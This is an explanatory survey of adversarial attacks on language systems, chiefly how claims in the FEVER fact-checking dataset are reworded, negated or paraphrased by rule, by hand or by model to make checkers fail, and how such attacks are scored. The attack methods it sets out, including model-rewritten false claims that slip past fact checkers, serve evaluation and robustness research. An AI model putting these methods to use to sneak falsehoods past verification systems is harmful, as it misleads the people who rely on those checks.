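# Generating adversarial test data for language systems automatically, by rule and by hand

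## What an adversarial example is and when it is valid

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a computer system, called the target system, answer wrongly, although the correct answer is clear to a careful reader. For a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an adversarial example might be a plainly hostile review that the program now labels positive because someone has replaced a few words with synonyms.

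Researchers build such inputs mainly to find faults that ordinary tests miss. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a system can score well by relying on quirks of that source, such as a stock phrase or a word that hints at the answer, and fail when the phrasing changes. Researchers also use adversarial examples as extra training data. Others could use them to get false statements past an automatic fact checker.

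Writing adversarial examples by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to generate them with programs. But a program that changes a sentence may also change the right answer. The target system's new answer may then be correct, in which case the attack hasn't found an error.

### Why text is harder than images

The term comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced it for pictures with a change too small for a person to see, which nevertheless altered a neural network's prediction. A cheap recipe followed from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For every pixel, compute whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the network's error, then shift every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

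$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here η is the change to the image, x the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error that training reduces. In one demonstration on photographs, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

A shift of that size cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the attacker can reuse the original label without checking it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" that replaces a human labeler. Attackers cannot rely on this shortcut with text.

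The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives the general form of the search. For an input x that the system f labels l, find the nearest input x′ that gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=l,\;\; f(x')=l',\;\; l \neq l'$$

This formula does not include the correct answer to x′. It assumes that x′ has the same correct answer as x because the two are close, which is safe with pixels. The survey points out that with words, it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and the gradient used in the image method is not available because words are discrete. A word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers also notice every change, and that replacing a single word can drastically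 alter the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of deleting a negation, which is enough to change the sentiment of a sentence.

Valid attacks on text do exist. Alzantot and colleagues searched for synonym swaps that change a system's answer. One of the systems they attacked judged whether a first sentence entails a second. Given "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and "A runner wants to head for the finish line", it answered entailment with 86% confidence. When "racer" replaced the second "runner", it answered contradiction, which is plainly wrong. To check that their swaps didn't change the correct answer, the researchers showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. That is reassuring for reviews but less so for short sentences, because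 one bad synonym rarely changes the sentiment of a long review but can easily change the meaning of a short sentence. The reviews averaged 229 words before the researchers cut them to 100 words. The second sentences in the entailment test averaged nine words, and the volunteers saw none of them.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answer questions about a passage. They avoided the problem by appending a new sentence to the passage and leaving the existing ones unchanged. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean once the passage ended with "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The attack exploits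 systems' failure to respond to changes in meaning, unlike image attacks, which exploit their sensitivity to meaningless changes. Jia and Liang also stated a requirement missing from the distance formula, that an example is valid only if a human reading the altered passage would still judge the recorded answer correct.

### Fact checking on the FEVER dataset

Much of the evidence on generated attacks comes from fact checking, and most of that comes from one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies of attacks on claims use FEVER or its 2019 successor. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) still used FEVER to test its attacks.

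The dataset, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *FEVER*, holds 185,445 claims. Each is a short sentence about one subject, 9.4 words long on average, so the worry about nine-word sentences applies in full. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims from them. They then altered the claims by rewording or negating them, by swapping in something similar or dissimilar, or by making them more specific or more general. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence checked each claim against Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels:

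- SUPPORTS: the evidence backs the claim.
- REFUTES: the evidence contradicts it.
- NOT ENOUGH INFO: Wikipedia does not settle it.

For the first two they also recorded the sentences that justify the label. The labels depend on what those sentences show, not on what is true in the world, and the guidelines apply this strictly. For example, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO if the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

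A system under test receives only the claim. Most systems work in two steps. Retrieval searches Wikipedia for relevant pages and then for relevant sentences. Inference compares the claim with those sentences and picks a label. An attack can succeed at either step. For example, a reworded claim may lead retrieval to the wrong page.

The FEVER score demands success at both. A SUPPORTS or REFUTES answer earns a point only if the label is right and the system has also returned at least one complete set of evidence. For the claim "Lily James has been on TV", a sentence about her role in the television series *Just William* is enough by itself. A sentence about her part in *Downton Abbey* is not, unless the system also returns the one stating that *Downton Abbey* is a television drama. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, give the rule formally.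 In slightly condensed notation, over n claims:

$$\text{FEVER} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\hat{y}_i = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \big(y_i = \text{NOT ENOUGH INFO} \;\text{ or }\; E \subseteq \hat{E}_i \text{ for some } E \in \mathbf{E}_i\big)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The correct label is y, and the system's label is ŷ. **E** is the collection of acceptable evidence sets, and Ê is the set of sentences the system returned.

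The evidence requirement lowers scores. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for the dataset chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims but scored only 31.87% once evidence counted. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 23 teams entered the first public contest and that the best reached 68.21% on labels and 64.21% on the FEVER score.

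The score can reward a system that finds no evidence, because the answer NOT ENOUGH INFO requires none. A program that gives this answer to every claim scores 33.33% on a balanced test set, slightly more than that first system managed. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) tested the contest's best entries on reworded and negated claims. One system's score fell less than the others' because it answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to most of these claims.

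### The *Bullitt* example

One false claim in the dataset reads "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence sentence from Wikipedia names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the claim is labelled REFUTES. Thorne and Vlachos use this claim to show two things an attacker can do without looking for new evidence.

The attacker can reword the claim as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt." This is clumsier but equally false, so the label stays REFUTES. The attacker can also negate the claim to get "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni." The same evidence shows that this is true, so the label must change to SUPPORTS. Either version is a fair test. A system that labels the original correctly but gets a new version wrong has been relying on something other than the meaning.

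If a paraphrasing program produces the negated sentence by accident and copies the old label, as an image attack would, the test set will contain "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" with the label REFUTES. The scorer will then count the correct answer, SUPPORTS, as an error. A system that finds the evidence but skips the word "not" will answer REFUTES and get the point, so the test will reward the weakness that a negated claim should expose.

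Such cases are common. Thorne and colleagues found that an automatic rewriting method had deleted words such as "only" from claims, or turned "a" into "the", so that the old label no longer fitted. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) examines single words that change a fact checker's verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES when an attacker puts them in front of a claim. A frequent one was "none", but putting "none" in front of a true claim makes it false, so the fact checker had not made a mistake. An edit can also leave a claim without a clear label, and such an example cannot show that a system was wrong. If a synonym tool changed "directed" to "made" in the *Bullitt* claim, for instance, a careful reader could argue either way, since D'Antoni did produce the film.

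Thorne and colleagues define an adversarial example as valid if it is grammatical, has the right label and meets the rules of the task. Those rules differ from task to task. FEVER requires a claim to name its subject, because "He directed Bullitt" gives the retrieval step too little to search for. It also excludes spelling mistakes, so an attack that swaps letters inside words may be valid against a spam filter but is invalid on FEVER. Liu and colleagues also say that an attack should preserve fluency and label, so that failures reflect faulty reasoning and not sensitivity to noise. *AtomEval* (2026) found on FEVER that the usual success rate overstates how often attacks succeed with valid examples.

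The original FEVER dataset itself contains errors. Thorne and colleagues re-examined 227 of its examples and judged 91.2% to be correct. Most of the faulty ones had the right label but insufficient evidence, and four had the wrong label. An attack that reuses FEVER claims inherits these errors and may add its own.

### Who does which job

Building an adversarial claim involves writing the text, assigning the label, finding the evidence and rejecting bad cases, and the methods differ in who or what does each step.

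| Job | Rule-based attack | Human-in-the-loop attack | Fully automatic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | A program, from patterns that a person wrote | A person, or a model whose drafts people select and correct | A model |
| Assigning the label | The rule, which keeps or flips the old label | A person | The generator, with a second model as a check |
| Finding the evidence | Nobody: the old evidence stays | A person, unless the old evidence stays | Nobody: the generator starts from existing evidence |
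| Rejecting bad cases | Nobody, apart from spot checks | People | A model |

A rule-based attack applies fixed text transformations to existing examples. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 of them, including one that turns "X was directed by Y" into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y" and flips the label. A person uses judgement only when writing the rule, and the program then applies it to every sentence that fits the pattern, repeating any mistake the rule contains.

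In a human-in-the-loop attack, people write, select, correct or label the examples with help from a model. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 contest that invited teams to attack one another's systems. One team used the language model GPT-2 to draft claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages, while annotators labelled the claims and people added the evidence by hand. Another team wrote most of its claims itself. A model's help can also be limited to feedback. In this contest, teams could try out 50 claims twice a day and see how eight systems scored on them. The organisers then checked the submitted claims for correctness.

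In a fully automatic attack, no person judges the individual examples. Atanasova and colleagues called their method fully automatic. A program finds words that mislead the target, and GPT-2 uses a piece of evidence to generate a claim containing one of them. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, then discards claims with the wrong label. People rated the finished claims only to measure their quality.

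Some methods combine rules with human editing. Jia and Liang generated distracting sentences by rule, then paid crowd workers to fix the grammar and other workers to discard the failures. This method belongs with the human-in-the-loop attacks because people decided which sentences to keep.

### Automation against correctness

Thorne and Vlachos described the choice between these methods as a trade-off. Automation can produce many varied examples, but some of its changes accidentally alter the label or break the grammar, and a person then has to find and repair them. Someone who writes every claim by hand can be fairly sure of each one, but the work takes longer, and human writers fall into their own habits.

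The figures they gathered show how unreliable automatic generation was at the time. Iyyer and colleagues checked their own paraphrasing model and found that 17.7% to 22.3% of its outputs were not paraphrases and 14.0% to 19.3% were ungrammatical. Zhao and colleagues generated new sentences with a neural network, and in a pilot study of 20 examples, 81% of the judgements were that the new sentence was similar to the original. But a very similar sentence can still need the opposite label, as the negated *Bullitt* claim does.

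The trade-off is harder in FEVER because each claim needs evidence as well as a label. Annotators who write a claim from scratch must also find the sentences that support or refute it, and Thorne and colleagues considered an automatic search for them too error-prone. They therefore changed only the claim and kept the evidence, which takes little work but limits new claims to facts that the dataset already covers. They also could not add a distracting sentence, as Jia and Liang did, because a claim is a single sentence and the task treats Wikipedia as fixed.

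Rules are hard to place on a scale from manual to automatic. One rule can produce many claims with little effort, and a well-made rule usually gets the label right, but the claims resemble one another and can sound odd. The trade-off partly reflects the paraphrasing models and sentence generators of 2017 to 2019, and a program that wrote better or checked labels better would change it. Thorne and Vlachos penalize invalid examples by multiplying an attack's potency, the average error it causes across systems, by the share of its claims that met the guidelines.

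## Scoring an attack so that invalid examples do not count

A plain error count rewards an attack for its invalid examples, because systems are usually marked wrong on garbled or mislabelled claims. In their 2019 comparison of attacks on FEVER systems, Thorne and colleagues proposed two scores to correct for this, potency for the attacks and resilience for the systems.

### Potency and resilience

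The potency of an attack a is

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big(1 - f(\hat{Y}_{s,a}, Y_a)\Big)$$

Here S is the set of systems under attack and |S| is their number. Yₐ holds the correct answers the attacker recorded, and Ŷ the answers system s gave. The function f can be any score between 0 and 1. For fact checking it is the FEVER score, so 1 − f is the share of examples that the system fails. The formula averages that share over all the systems and multiplies it by cₐ, the correct rate, which is the share of the attack's examples that annotators find valid. Without cₐ, the result is the raw potency. An attack that makes systems fail 60% of the time has a potency of 60% if all its examples are valid and 30% if half of them are.

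Potency counts every failure, including those on claims the system would have got wrong without an attack. Ordinary claims therefore have a potency too, and an attack is only worth running if its potency is higher than theirs.

The resilience of a system s is

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a \, f(\hat{Y}_{s,a}, Y_a)}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

where A is the set of attacks. This is a weighted average of the system's scores, with the correct rates as weights. A system loses little by failing an attack whose examples are mostly invalid.

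### The 2019 comparison

Thorne and colleagues tested six systems: the four best entries from the first FEVER contest and two weaker baselines. One of their three attacks applied hand-written rules. Another used SEARs, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues in which a program searches for word replacements that seem to keep the meaning but change a model's answer. They ran this search three times: against the contest winner with all 9,999 development claims, against the winner with only 1,000 of them, and against a classifier of film reviews.

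The last attack was automatic paraphrase. A program replaced nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, then translated the sentence into another language and back. The translation model assigned each result a probability. The researchers ranked the results by probability and discarded the top and bottom quarters, because some of the highest-ranked sentences just repeated words.

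For each attack, the researchers drew 1,000 examples, balanced across the three labels, and ran all six systems on them. Some attacks had produced more than 10,000 claims, too many to read, so they estimated each attack's correct rate from a random sample of about 100, which they annotated blind. They checked whether each claim was grammatical and whether the original evidence justified its label. They also scored a sample of unmodified FEVER claims.

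| Attack | Raw potency (%) | Correct rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| Machine-found rules, all development claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| Machine-found rules, 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| Machine-found rules, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| Automatic paraphrase with synonyms | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

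The paraphrases caused the most errors but ranked last, because only about a third of them were valid. Readers could understand them, but many were ungrammatical, and some used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Others replaced a name with a pronoun, which FEVER's rules forbid.

Only the hand-written rules scored higher than the unmodified claims. On these figures, picking existing claims at random would have been a better way to find valid claims that the six systems get wrong than using any of the machine-made attacks.

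The fourth-placed contest entry has the highest resilience score, 58.66%, ahead of the contest winner at 51.09%. The two baselines came last, at 26.86% and 22.28%. The new leader is the system that answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to most of the rule-based claims, and its resilience is slightly higher than its ordinary FEVER score of 57.04%. The choice of attacks also helped it, because adding variants of one attack gives that attack more weight in the score. The three sets of machine-found rules come from one method but carry 58% of the total weight, and this system scored 68.67% on the set derived from film reviews.

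### How much 100 annotated claims can settle

A correct rate estimated from about 100 claims is imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion c, estimated from n examples, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

For the best machine-found rules, c is 0.625 and n is about 100, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 9.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by the raw potency of 57.84% gives a margin of 5.5 points for the adjusted potency. The true adjusted potency could be between about 31% and 42%.

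A ranking of two attacks holds if the difference between their potencies is larger than the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error.

| Ranking | Gap (points) | Margin (points) | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules above unmodified claims | 13.1 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Unmodified claims above best machine-found rules | 7.3 | 5.7 | Yes, narrowly |
| Unmodified claims above paraphrase | 21.1 | 6.3 | Yes |
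| Best machine-found rules above paraphrase | 13.8 | 8.2 | Yes |
| Best machine-found rules above those from 1,000 claims | 6.5 | 7.6 | No |
| Film-review rules above paraphrase | 1.4 | 7.7 | No |

The paraphrase attack's last place is uncertain because it could easily have finished above the film-review rules, but the finding that it scored below unmodified claims is reliable. The search over all development claims took more than two months, compared with about a day for 1,000 claims, but the annotation is not enough to show that the longer search produced a more potent attack.

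These margins are slightly too small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small test sets with known success rates. With 100 examples, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval can also include impossible values. For the unmodified claims, with a correct rate of 97%, it runs up to 100.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0% for the unmodified claims and 52.7% to 71.4% for the best machine-found rules, where it is close to the usual interval.

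The raw potencies also have sampling error, because each comes from 1,000 examples. In the worst case, this raises the margin of error on the difference between unmodified claims and the best machine-found rules from 5.7 to 6.7 points, still just under the difference of 7.3 points. Annotating more claims would reduce the margin most. For a correct rate of 62.5%, a 3-point margin requires about 1,000 annotated claims, as many as the systems were scored on.

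### A larger rerun

Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 examples per attack, a larger set of hand-written rules and five systems. He kept the four contest entries but replaced the two weak baselines with one stronger system. The annotated sample grew to 900 claims, still only about 100 per attack.

This time he tested translation into another language and back both with and without the synonym step. Without it, 79.4% of the paraphrases were valid and the potency was 36.76%, compared with 33.78% for unmodified claims and 39.47% to 40.33% for three kinds of hand-written rules. With synonyms, only 33.3% were valid, almost the same as in 2019, and the potency was 19.08%. So the synonyms caused most of the loss in validity and potency, and the 2019 result does not show how automatic paraphrase performs in general.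 The evidence that paraphrase without synonyms beats unmodified claims is still weak, because the gap is 3.0 points and the margin of error is about 4.2. The gaps between it and the hand-written rules are also within the margin of error.

The results for machine-found rules changed more. In 2019, rules aimed at a fact checker produced valid examples more often than rules derived from film reviews. In the rerun, 66.9% of the film-review examples were valid, compared with 18.3% to 27.5% of those aimed at three fact-checking models. Some of the fact-checking rules ended claims with phrases such as ", not a movie", which the evidence rarely supports. The correct rate depends heavily on which model the search targets, so a single rate for all machine-found rules would hide this difference.

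Potencies from the two experiments are not directly comparable. The potency of the hand-written rules fell from 56.53% to about 40%, mostly because their raw potency fell from 63.16% to between 42% and 45%, while their correct rates hardly changed. The raw potency of unmodified claims also fell, from 44.79% to 37.04%. A potency is hard to interpret without knowing which systems it was measured on and how unmodified claims scored on those same systems.

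The correct rate also depends on what the annotators check. In Thorne's procedure, annotators checked SUPPORTS and REFUTES labels against the original evidence. NOT ENOUGH INFO claims have no such evidence, so annotators checked whether the new claim followed from the old one. This check can miss a wrong label. For example, if the evidence only calls Shakira a Colombian singer, "Shakira is a Canadian singer" is NOT ENOUGH INFO. "Shakira is a singer" follows from that claim and so passes the check, but the evidence supports it, so its label should be SUPPORTS.

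### What multiplying two averages assumes

Potency is meant to measure how often an attack produces an example that is valid and that a system gets wrong. The formula multiplies the share of examples that systems fail by the share that are valid, rather than counting the examples that meet both conditions. This gives the right answer only if systems fail equally often on valid and invalid examples.

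That is doubtful, because wrong labels and missing names both tend to make systems fail more often on the invalid examples, and potency then overstates the attack. The opposite can also happen, as when a system ignores the "not" in the mislabelled *Bullitt* claim and is marked correct.

The published figures limit how far off potency can be. If a system fails a share e of the examples and a share c is valid, the share that is both must satisfy

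$$\max(0,\; e + c - 1) \;\le\; \text{share valid and failed} \;\le\; \min(e,\; c)$$

For the paraphrase attack, the average e is 65.64% and c is 34%. These add up to slightly less than 100%, so going by the averages, every failure could have been on an invalid example, which would make the true figure 0. The systems could also have failed every valid example, which would make it 34%. The reported potency of 22.32% lies between these limits.

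Scores for the individual systems narrow the range a little. The two baselines failed 72.17% and 79.28% of the paraphrases, more than the 66% that were invalid, so they must have failed some valid ones. That raises the minimum to 3.2%. The same calculation for the other attacks, taking the correct rates as exact, gives these limits:

| Attack | Potency (%) | Lowest possible share (%) | Highest possible share (%) |
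|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 56.5 | 52.7 | 63.2 |
| Unmodified claims | 43.5 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Best machine-found rules | 36.2 | 20.3 | 53.7 |
| Automatic paraphrase with synonyms | 22.3 | 3.2 | 34.0 |

The hand-written rules score higher than unmodified claims, and the paraphrases score lower, however much the examples that cause errors overlap with the valid ones. The best machine-found rules could score higher or lower, depending on that overlap. Ranking them below unmodified claims relies on an untested assumption about the overlap, and even then the difference is barely larger than the sampling error.

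Results from *AtomEval* show that the assumption that errors and validity are independent can fail badly. GPT-4.1 rewrote 400 false claims in a colloquial style, and two fact checkers judged the results. The attack changed 17.07% of the initially correct verdicts of a checker based on Gemma-7B, but only 2.40% counting just the rewrites that kept the original proposition (the validity-aware success rate, VASR). For a checker based on BERT, an older and smaller language model, the figures were 12.69% and 10.27%. Under independence, the second figure divided by the first would equal the share of valid rewrites. That share must be similar for both checkers because they judged nearly the same rewrites, but the ratio is 14% for the Gemma checker and 81% for the BERT checker, so no single correction factor could fix both scores.

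The remedy is to judge validity and failure on the same example:

$$\text{Joint share}(a) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, e_{s,i}$$

Here N is the number of annotated examples, vᵢ is 1 if example i is valid, e is 1 if system s fails that example, and both are 0 otherwise. This takes no extra annotation, since a researcher only has to run the systems on the examples already annotated. The estimate is somewhat noisier because it cannot use the unannotated examples. For the paraphrase attack, with 100 annotated claims and a joint share near 22%, the margin would be up to 8 points, compared with 6 for potency. But potency's margin leaves out the error from assuming independence, which could be much larger.

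An earlier definition already had this property. In their March 2019 report, Thorne and Vlachos first discard the examples that fail the guidelines, then compute the average error on the accepted ones and multiply it by the acceptance rate. The number of accepted examples cancels:

$$\frac{\text{failed and accepted}}{\text{accepted}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{submitted}} = \frac{\text{failed and accepted}}{\text{submitted}}$$

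The later conference paper computes the error on all examples, valid or not, before multiplying by the correct rate, so the cancellation no longer works. The March report was not fully exact in practice either, because it inspected only 300 of its 1,000 rule-based claims, accepted 90% of those, and used that rate to scale 62.58% down to 56.32%.

The change in definition is easy to miss because the names changed too. In March, "potency" meant the error on accepted examples, and "adjusted potency" meant the scaled figure. In the conference paper, "potency" means the scaled figure. Liu and colleagues still listed potency and adjusted potency as separate measures in 2025, so readers have to check whether a paper's potency figure includes the correct rate and which examples the systems were scored on.

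For the 2019 contest, Thorne and colleagues annotated every claim that the teams submitted, so the correct rates had no sampling error. They could also have counted valid failures directly, but they scored the teams by multiplying the two averages.

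## Writing transformation rules

Thorne and Vlachos guessed that the annotators who wrote FEVER's thousands of claims probably reused a few stock constructions, and that a system trained on the claims may come to depend on those constructions. They based their hand-written rules on this guess, and the rules were the only attack to beat unmodified claims in the 2019 comparison.

### From frequent phrases to rules

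Thorne and Vlachos first counted pairs of adjacent words in the training claims. "Is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" were among the most frequent. For each common construction they wrote a pattern, which picks out claims of that form and splits them into parts, and templates that reassemble the parts into new claims. They also decided whether each rule keeps the label or reverses it. The 65 rules are of three kinds:

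| Kind | Rules | Pattern | Template | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-keeping rewrite | 23 | X was directed by Y | Y is the director of X | Stays |
| Simple negation | 19 | X was an Y | X was not an Y | SUPPORTS and REFUTES swap |
| Complex negation | 23 | X was directed by Y | There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y | SUPPORTS and REFUTES swap |

A complex negation combines a rewrite with a negation. Neither kind of negation applies to NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

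Swapping the label is safe only if the new claim is true exactly when the old one is false, and not every template meets that condition. One simple negation turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". The swap works if the original claim is true. If the original is false because X was born somewhere else, the new claim is also false, but the swap would label it SUPPORTS. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), which edits the numbers in claims, avoids this risk by flipping labels only from true to false, because a claim can be false for several reasons.

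The patterns matched 2,708 of the 9,999 development claims, and the templates turned these into 29,495 new ones, about eleven for each original. This yield is high, but the rules don't apply to the other 73% of the claims.

### Which rules caused the errors

All six systems lost accuracy. The table gives the fall in percentage points, counting the labels but not the evidence. The first column of figures comes from a sample balanced across the three labels, and the others come from all the claims each kind of rule produced.

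| System | All rules | Label-keeping | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker baseline | 11.3 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| Stronger baseline | 11.4 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| UNC (contest winner) | 22.1 | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| UCL (second) | 23.2 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Athene (third) | 29.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Papelo (fourth) | 19.0 | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |

The two baselines' accuracy fell least, from about 51% to about 39%, but they had started closer to the 33% that guessing would give. Athene started at 68% and ended slightly below both baselines.

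Negation did more damage than rewriting in every system except Athene. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the systems rely on word overlap. A negated claim shares nearly all its words with the evidence, so a system that mostly matches words will miss the reversal.

However, part of the difference comes from the test itself, because negated claims are all labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Papelo answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to most of the rule-based claims, which is never right for a negated claim, and its accuracy on complex negations was only 30%. Athene mostly answered SUPPORTS. Always answering SUPPORTS would score 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three. Athene scored 57% and 53% on the two kinds of negation and 40% on the rewrites, so its apparent resistance to negation may come almost entirely from answering SUPPORTS so often.

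Thorne and Vlachos also gave two inference models the correct evidence, which removes retrieval errors. Accuracy still fell by 12 and 16 points on rewrites, by 31 and 32 on simple negations, and by 33 and 40 on complex ones. The weakness is therefore mainly in inference. The rules mostly reorder words and add very common ones, which has little effect on a keyword search. For most systems, the share of correct evidence found fell by only 2 to 6 points. Papelo's fell by 20, because it selected sentences with an entailment classifier instead of by keywords.

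### How a rule goes wrong

Of the 300 claims that Thorne and Vlachos inspected, 30 failed. One came from an original claim that was already ungrammatical, and eight came from claims with more complex wording than the rules allowed for. The other 21 failed because a template used "it" for a person. Correcting that mistake would have raised the share of accepted claims from 90% to 97%, the same as for unmodified FEVER claims. A practical advantage of rules is that repairing a faulty template fixes every claim it produced.

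But the check covered only grammar and sense, so it could have missed a wrong label of the "never born" kind. Thorne and colleagues also checked labels in their later comparison, which used 61 rules, and the correct rate was nearly the same. The largest group of failures in that comparison came from patterns that matched sentences their author had not foreseen. For example, the rule that turns "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X" usually works, but it turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". The pattern matches only the string "is a", so it doesn't distinguish a name from a description.

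### Letting a program find the rules

A person who writes rules has to guess where a system is weak. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead derives its rules, called SEARs, from the system's own mistakes. The method needs only the system's answers, not its internals, and has five steps.

1. **Paraphrase.** A program translates each sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which yields many candidate paraphrases.
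2. **Keep the flips.** It runs the target system on the candidates and keeps those that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
3. **Generalise.** It reduces each change to a replacement rule. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the smallest rule is "What → Which". The program also proposes narrower versions, such as "What + noun → Which + noun".
4. **Filter and select.** It discards rules that often change the meaning. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?". From the rest it picks a small set that causes many different errors.
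5. **Accept or reject.** People read the selected rules and keep those that preserve meaning.

The filter depends on a score for how well a paraphrase x′ preserves the meaning of a sentence x:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x out of English and back gives x′. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread over all of them, so raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. The score therefore divides P(x′ | x) by the probability of getting x back. The program treats two sentences as equivalent if the score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from crowd workers' judgements. It keeps a rule if at least 90% of the rule's outputs are expected to be equivalent to the original sentences.

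The selection step then looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximizes

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \cdot \mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here r(x) is the result of applying rule r to sentence x, and SEA is 1 if r(x) is equivalent to x and changes the system's answer, and 0 otherwise. Only the best rule for each sentence counts, so a rule that causes only the same errors as another adds nothing. Finding the best set of rules is too slow, so the program adds one rule at a time, choosing the one that raises the total most.

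Even simple rules can cause errors. Changing "What + noun" to "Which + noun" made a system that answers questions about images get 3.9% of its previously correct answers wrong, because its training questions never began with "Which". Changing "is" to "was" made a film-review classifier misclassify 4% of the reviews it had previously classified correctly.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules themselves. Their rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about images and 3.3% of those about reviews. The machine-found rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and they spent less time judging those rules than writing their own.

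However, human review of the rules is essential. Out of 20 rules, the experts accepted 17.3 on average for film reviews but only 8.7 for questions about images. For example, they rejected the rule "on → in", which works for "What is on the background?" but changes the meaning of many other questions.

Thorne and colleagues describe no such vetting for FEVER, which may help explain why so many of the resulting claims were invalid. Changing "a" to "the" rarely matters in a film review but can make a short factual claim false or meaningless. Other rules changed quantifiers or deleted "only". For example, "Lily James has only been on TV" is false, since she has also made films, but deleting "only" makes it true.

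The search is also slow on large datasets because the number of queries to the target system grows with the square of the number of claims. Ten times as many claims require about a hundred times as many queries, which fits the increase from a day to over two months in the 2019 comparison.

### Rules for inference and sentiment

Rules can avoid the labelling problem if the edit cannot change the answer in any sentence. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built several tests this way for NLI models, which compare one text, the premise, with another, the hypothesis. They first sorted a leading model's errors by apparent cause, then wrote rules to reproduce the main types of error on a large scale.

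Word overlap was the most common cause, at 29% of the errors. The test for it adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis. Because that phrase is always true, it doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, so the label stays the same. The model's accuracy nevertheless fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. The sentences are odd, but annotators' labels still matched the recorded ones in 91% of cases.

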